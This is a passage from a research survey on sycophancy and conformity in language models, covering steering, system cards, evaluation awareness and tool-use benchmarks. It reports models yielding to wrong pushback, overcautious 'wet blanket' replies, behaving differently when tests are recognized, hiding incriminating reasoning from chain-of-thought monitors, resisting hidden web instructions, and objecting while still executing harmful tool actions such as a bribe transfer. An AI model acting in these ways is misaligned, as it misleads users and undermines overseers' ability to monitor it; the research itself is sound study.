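These experiments tested how models respond to wrong opinions or unsupported pushback. The opinion heads seem to carry whatever the user believes, so removing them might also make a model ignore a user who is right. Shapira and colleagues found this side effect when they zeroed the numbers that contributed to sycophancy. Before using steering in a medical assistant, for instance, a developer would need to check whether the assistant still accepted corrections from doctors.

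Character training tries to give a model general traits, such as honesty and openness to other views. In the method Anthropic described in 2024, a model writes messages relevant to a trait, answers each in several ways and ranks its own answers by how well they show the trait. These rankings replace human ratings, which removes the influence of raters who like being agreed with. A well-chosen trait can also support both halves of selective updating, since an honest person admits real mistakes but doesn't admit to ones they didn't make. But the model doing the ranking may be sycophantic too. The effect of character training is also hard to measure, because companies usually change many other things between models.

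### What recent system cards report

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model and what it found. In its 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model followed the company's constitution more closely than Sonnet 4.6 did and was markedly less sycophantic. As a side effect, Anthropic saw slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning ones that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

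Sonnet 5 improved on its predecessor in Anthropic's own tests, but it still often gave in to persistent users in outside tests. It adopted most of the users' suggestions in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues and eventually endorsed most of the false premises in SPINE. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 mentioned more often than earlier models that it was being tested. This has had only modest effects on its behavior so far, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that a model will act the same way with real users as it does in tests.

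OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports progress against more hostile forms of pressure. In one test, Astra resisted better than earlier models when an attacker sought harmful help over several turns and adjusted its strategy after each reply. In another, web pages or documents contained hidden instructions meant to take control of the model. Astra resisted these 99.79 percent of the time, compared with 96.23 percent for its predecessor, so it failed about one-eighteenth as often.

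That is a large improvement, but success is easier to define in this test than in a disagreement. A model should never let a stranger's web page override its user, so complete firmness is correct here. When OpenAI tested how Astra handles harmful requests, it also checked for the opposite mistake and found that Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless ones. The equivalent check for pushback would measure how many valid corrections a model accepts.

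OpenAI attributes Astra's better behavior to changes throughout training, from the mix of text in the first stage to the grading in the last. This is close to what Yang and colleagues recommend for sycophancy. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating information in its chain of thought. If this also happens when a user pushes back, it will be harder to catch the model working out one answer and giving another.

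## How far the human findings carry over to models

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and the classic experiments on conformity and obedience are among the easiest to recognize. Training data describes these experiments many times, usually with the results. A model that follows a wrong majority may therefore be imitating descriptions of Asch's subjects.

### Recognizing the experiment

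*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026) reviews 576 simulations of social behavior with language models. The researchers showed the instructions from these simulations to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what each experiment was about. The models were right 65 percent of the time overall and 84 percent for experiments on conformity and peer influence. A model that can name an experiment when asked may not have thought of it while taking part, though some agents in one simulation of friendships cited the relevant theory in their reasoning.

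The researchers also disguised an existing conformity experiment by replacing its summary of other people's answers with a round-table discussion. Models changed their answers less often with the discussion; the odds of a change were about 1.5 times as high with the summary. But a majority is also harder to count in a discussion, so the drop may have little to do with whether the models recognized the experiment.

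*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raised the same problem about a matching game like the one Flint and colleagues used. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Agents that settle on one word could therefore be applying what they learned from their training data. People also apply theory they have learned, and economics students are more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the researchers whom Barrie and Törnberg had criticized, argued that groups of models can still produce patterns of their own. That seems right for some findings, because knowing the theory would help agents agree on a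 word but would not help them choose between "her" and "his."

A preprint from August 2026 describes a more direct way to tell whether a model has a real tendency or is recalling a known result. It covers five classic experiments, each in four forms. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and the material was either the textbook version or an invented equivalent. For Asch's experiment, the invented version replaced the lines with strings of symbols, and in both versions five scripted participants gave the same wrong answer before the model replied. A real tendency should appear even when the prompt doesn't name the experiment, but an effect that comes from recalling a famous result should weaken when the material is new.

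| Followed the wrong majority | Routine task, lines | Routine task, symbols | Named, lines | Named, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.9% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 39.2% |

GPT-OSS-120B conformed only when the prompt said it was taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. In some replies it identified the correct line and then said it was following the group. It may have recognized the experiment and played the part of a subject, or it may have taken the word "conformity" as an instruction. Naming a different experiment in the prompt would help distinguish these explanations, but the preprint reports no such test. The findings of zero conformity also come from only three models on easy questions. Soffer et al. and Bellina et al. found conformity in other models on other tasks.

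Persona prompts also affected how often models conformed. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B followed the majority 46 percent of the time on lines but only 4 percent on symbols, as would be expected if it were recalling the experiment. GPT-OSS-120B followed the majority 97 percent of the time on lines and 86 percent on symbols, so its behavior did not depend on the lines. A sentence describing the model as skeptical and comfortable disagreeing removed conformity in all three models. These descriptions are close to instructions, so the results may reflect obedience to the prompt more than personality.

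The other four experiments, run only on GPT-OSS-120B, each gave a different pattern. For example, people's estimates drift toward an arbitrary number they have just seen. The model ignored such a number when it could recall the real figure. When the quantity was invented, it copied the number almost exactly, which may be a sensible use of the only information available. Both results held whether or not the prompt named the experiment. In another experiment, the model never showed the human reluctance to abandon a project after investing heavily in it. The preprint therefore recommends a separate "replication profile" for each effect instead of one score for how humanlike a model is.

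### When a model treats the scene as fiction

Even a model that does not recognize Milgram's experiment may realize that the scenario is fictional, because real shock machines are not operated through a chat window. This could make it yield more, because it is playing an ordinary employee or because nobody will get hurt. It could also make the model yield less, if it suspects a safety test or takes several identical answers as a sign of a trick. Human subjects can be suspicious too, and some of Milgram's doubted that the shocks were real, but they are not usually told to play someone else.

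The 2026 experiment in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* tested how much such instructions matter. Agents that disagreed with a group had been told to try to fit in. Removing that goal lowered conformity by about 14 percentage points on average across eight models, and GPT-4o's rate fell from 86.9 to 65.2 percent. Most of the conformity remained without the instruction. But the agents were still playing assigned parts in a conversation and may have drawn on familiar stories about people who keep quiet in groups.

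*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to harmful requests framed as real, graded or hypothetical. Thirty-five open models complied with 18.0 percent of the requests in their original form. The rate fell to 12.2 percent when the prompt called the situation real and to 13.2 percent when it said that a grader would assess the response. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model, Qwen2 7B, but most models showed no reliable change. Compliance fell under both the real and the graded framing, so the results do not fit a simple pattern of models behaving well in tests and badly elsewhere.

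A model may not interpret a situation the way the prompt describes it. Models can also react to a test's format without detecting its purpose. Gemma 2 9B distinguished test conversations from real ones somewhat better than chance, scoring 0.68 where guessing would score 0.5. Its score fell to 0.51 when Nayan and colleagues used tests and real requests that came in the same formats.

A model can recognize that it is being tested without saying so in its chain of thought, so reading the chain of thought is not enough to detect this recognition. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints, which are optional notes in computer code, when it judges that it is being tested. The notes can reveal recognition that the model never mentions. Researchers have also used steering to strengthen or weaken models' recognition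 of tests, and the effect on safety-related behavior varied in size and direction between models. They could use the same method to study conformity. If a model stops following the majority when steering makes it treat the situation as real use, its earlier conformity was probably part of playing out a fictional scenario.

Test scenarios can also be checked against records of real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, compares them with the institute's own sessions with a coding assistant. It warns that some suspicion of being tested may be unavoidable, because models are rarely given the most dangerous tasks outside tests.

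### Objecting in words and complying in action

The Dutch students' predictions that they would refuse an unethical request were a poor guide to what students did. A model's words can also differ from its actions, even within a single reply. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models simulated workplace tools for jobs such as filtering candidates, deleting files and sending messages. It tested them on 108 plainly wrongful requests, such as deleting emails before a court could ask for them, each in Portuguese, English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi. Each request had six versions, five of which added one sentence of pressure. Half of the runs included an instruction to refuse unethical requests. Another model judged whether the tool use carried out the harm.

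| Pressure | Example | Harmful action with the ethical instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.35% | 12.27% |
| Peers | "Everyone here does it this way" | 1.74% | 10.68% |
| Urgency | "The deadline is in one hour" | 2.49% | 14.03% |
| Authority | "The VP of operations called" | 3.04% | 14.76% |
| Small step | "just a small extension of what we already approved" | 3.14% | 15.02% |
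| Claimed approval | "Legal already reviewed it" | 3.79% | 15.10% |

No kind of pressure raised harmful action by as much as 3 points, while leaving out the ethical instruction raised it by about 11. The appeal to peers even reduced harmful action. Bonás and colleagues suggest that models may recognize the appeal as manipulation. The wording may matter too, because the example calls the practice the department's "informal procedure," which hints that a proper one exists. In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, telling models that others did the same raised compliance by 19 points, so a principle of human influence evidently does not have a fixed effect on models.

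The averages mostly reflect a few models. Five of the 30, from the Qwen3 and Llama families, committed about 70 percent of the harmful actions, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 committed none. Language made a large difference for some models. With the ethical instruction, Llama 3.1 8B carried out 1 percent of the requests in English and 40 percent in Hindi. But none of the 40 comparisons between English and another language found a statistically reliable difference in the effect of pressure.

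In 8.6 percent of the cases where a model made a substantive tool call, the judge found that the model had refused or objected in words but still done the harm. The exact rate is uncertain, because a human check of 83 Portuguese cases implied a range of 5 to 24 percent. In one case, Qwen3 14B was asked to bribe an environmental inspector, ordered a transfer of 50,000 reais, and then warned that bribery was prohibited. This looks more like Milgram's experiments, where people protested but still pressed the switch, than like public compliance.

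A model can also seem well behaved because it cannot use the tools. Bonás and colleagues checked for this by pairing 11 of the harmful requests with legitimate tasks that needed the same tools. The models completed 83 percent of the legitimate tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the legitimate task in all 110 of its attempts and carried out none of the paired harmful requests, so a lack of ability does not fully explain its restraint.

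### Inherited habits, evidence or repetition

A model may follow its peers for different reasons than people do, even in a realistic and unfamiliar task. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model learns from text to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, the assistant could inherit the social habits of the people who wrote the text. Anthropic's shorter version, *The persona selection model*, gives the example of assistants that express distress when users badger them to behave unethically. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that an assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers may have values its developers did not intend.

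Some evidence suggests that assistants keep something of these characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for character traits within the first 0.22 percent of OLMo 3's text-prediction training, and most of these directions could still steer the finished assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that two models trained only to predict text tended to continue as helpful human types when steered toward the assistant character. Neither result shows that assistants inherit conformity. Stronger evidence for that comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that most of Llama's opinion heads were present before assistant training, and from the experiment by Bito and colleagues, in which a named ballot changed votes.

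Later training can also weaken the resemblance to people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predicted the choices of 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. Models that had only learned to predict text did better than their assistant versions in almost every comparison. In the Qwen family, the average gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These differences are small and do not measure conformity, but they appear across many kinds of task and are a reason to expect human results to become a less reliable guide to assistants. Adding a participant's age, nationality and other details barely improved the predictions, so asking a model to imagine a particular person does not make it a good substitute for that person.

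The rival explanation is that models conform without any social habits. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked six small open models a question, showed them six lines asserting a wrong answer, and asked again, varying only the supposed source of the lines.

| What the model read after a correct answer | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check, with no answer suggested | 10.3% |
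| The wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from numbered people | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer from named peers, in a conversational style | 66.8% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Hu and Qu conclude that models treat a repeated answer as evidence, and that an expert panel merely gives it more weight. The effect doesn't seem to require a speaker. Models might attribute a bare "The answer is B" to the user, but they also abandoned 67.7 percent of their right answers when the wrong one appeared in a corrupted log. Weighing evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because in a separate test two of the models gave up 52 percent of their right answers after a prompt described the assertions as an unrelated random string. That looks more like copying or continuing a pattern. Larger current models may do this less, since the ones Rajasekaran and Vasileiou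 tested never adopted an obviously unsuitable word.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things when a majority's answer adds no information. Suppose seven colleagues insist on a wrong date because they all read the same misprint, and the model has already read the correction. A model that weighs evidence well should keep its answer. One that continues patterns should move toward the repeated date by the same amount whether or not the colleagues will see its reply. One that has inherited human social habits should yield more when the colleagues will see its reply, especially if it expects to work with them again. To test this, researchers would need to tell the model whether its reply will be seen without hinting at which answer the researchers want.

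### What would count as strong evidence

A strong test would use unfamiliar material, such as the invented rules of a fictional warehouse, and never mention conformity or obedience. Afterward, in a separate conversation, the researchers could ask the model what it thought the task was for. The versions with and without social pressure should match in length, layout and difficulty. A version that only asks the model to check its answer would also help, as would one that gives the group's answer without attributing it to anyone. Without these controls, the 10 percent of answers that changed in Hu and Qu's experiment when nobody suggested an alternative would count as conformity.

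The colleagues should be right about half the time, unlike Asch's majority on the critical trials. The researchers also need a meaningful answer key; the moral questions in Kim and Flanigan's experiment were weak in this respect. If the model is an agent, the researchers should record what it does to the warehouse's stock as well as what it says about the request, and include legitimate orders that need the same tools.

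Researchers should run each question many times, but 100 runs of one model are more like asking one person 100 times than asking 100 people. Asch's 37 percent conformity rate combined people who never yielded with people who always did. The same rate for a model could mean that it yields every time on about a third of the questions. A strong test therefore needs many questions, wordings and models as well as many runs.

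Researchers' choices of model and wording can also change the result. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) describe rerunning a human experiment on models as translation. They repeated an experiment in which groups agree on a fair way to distribute income before learning their own share. The AI groups favored the same principle as people but agreed on it far more uniformly, and their judgments varied with the model and the language used to describe the agents. A researcher who tried several versions and published only the most humanlike result could make almost any parallel look convincing, so Deck and colleagues recommend documenting every such choice.
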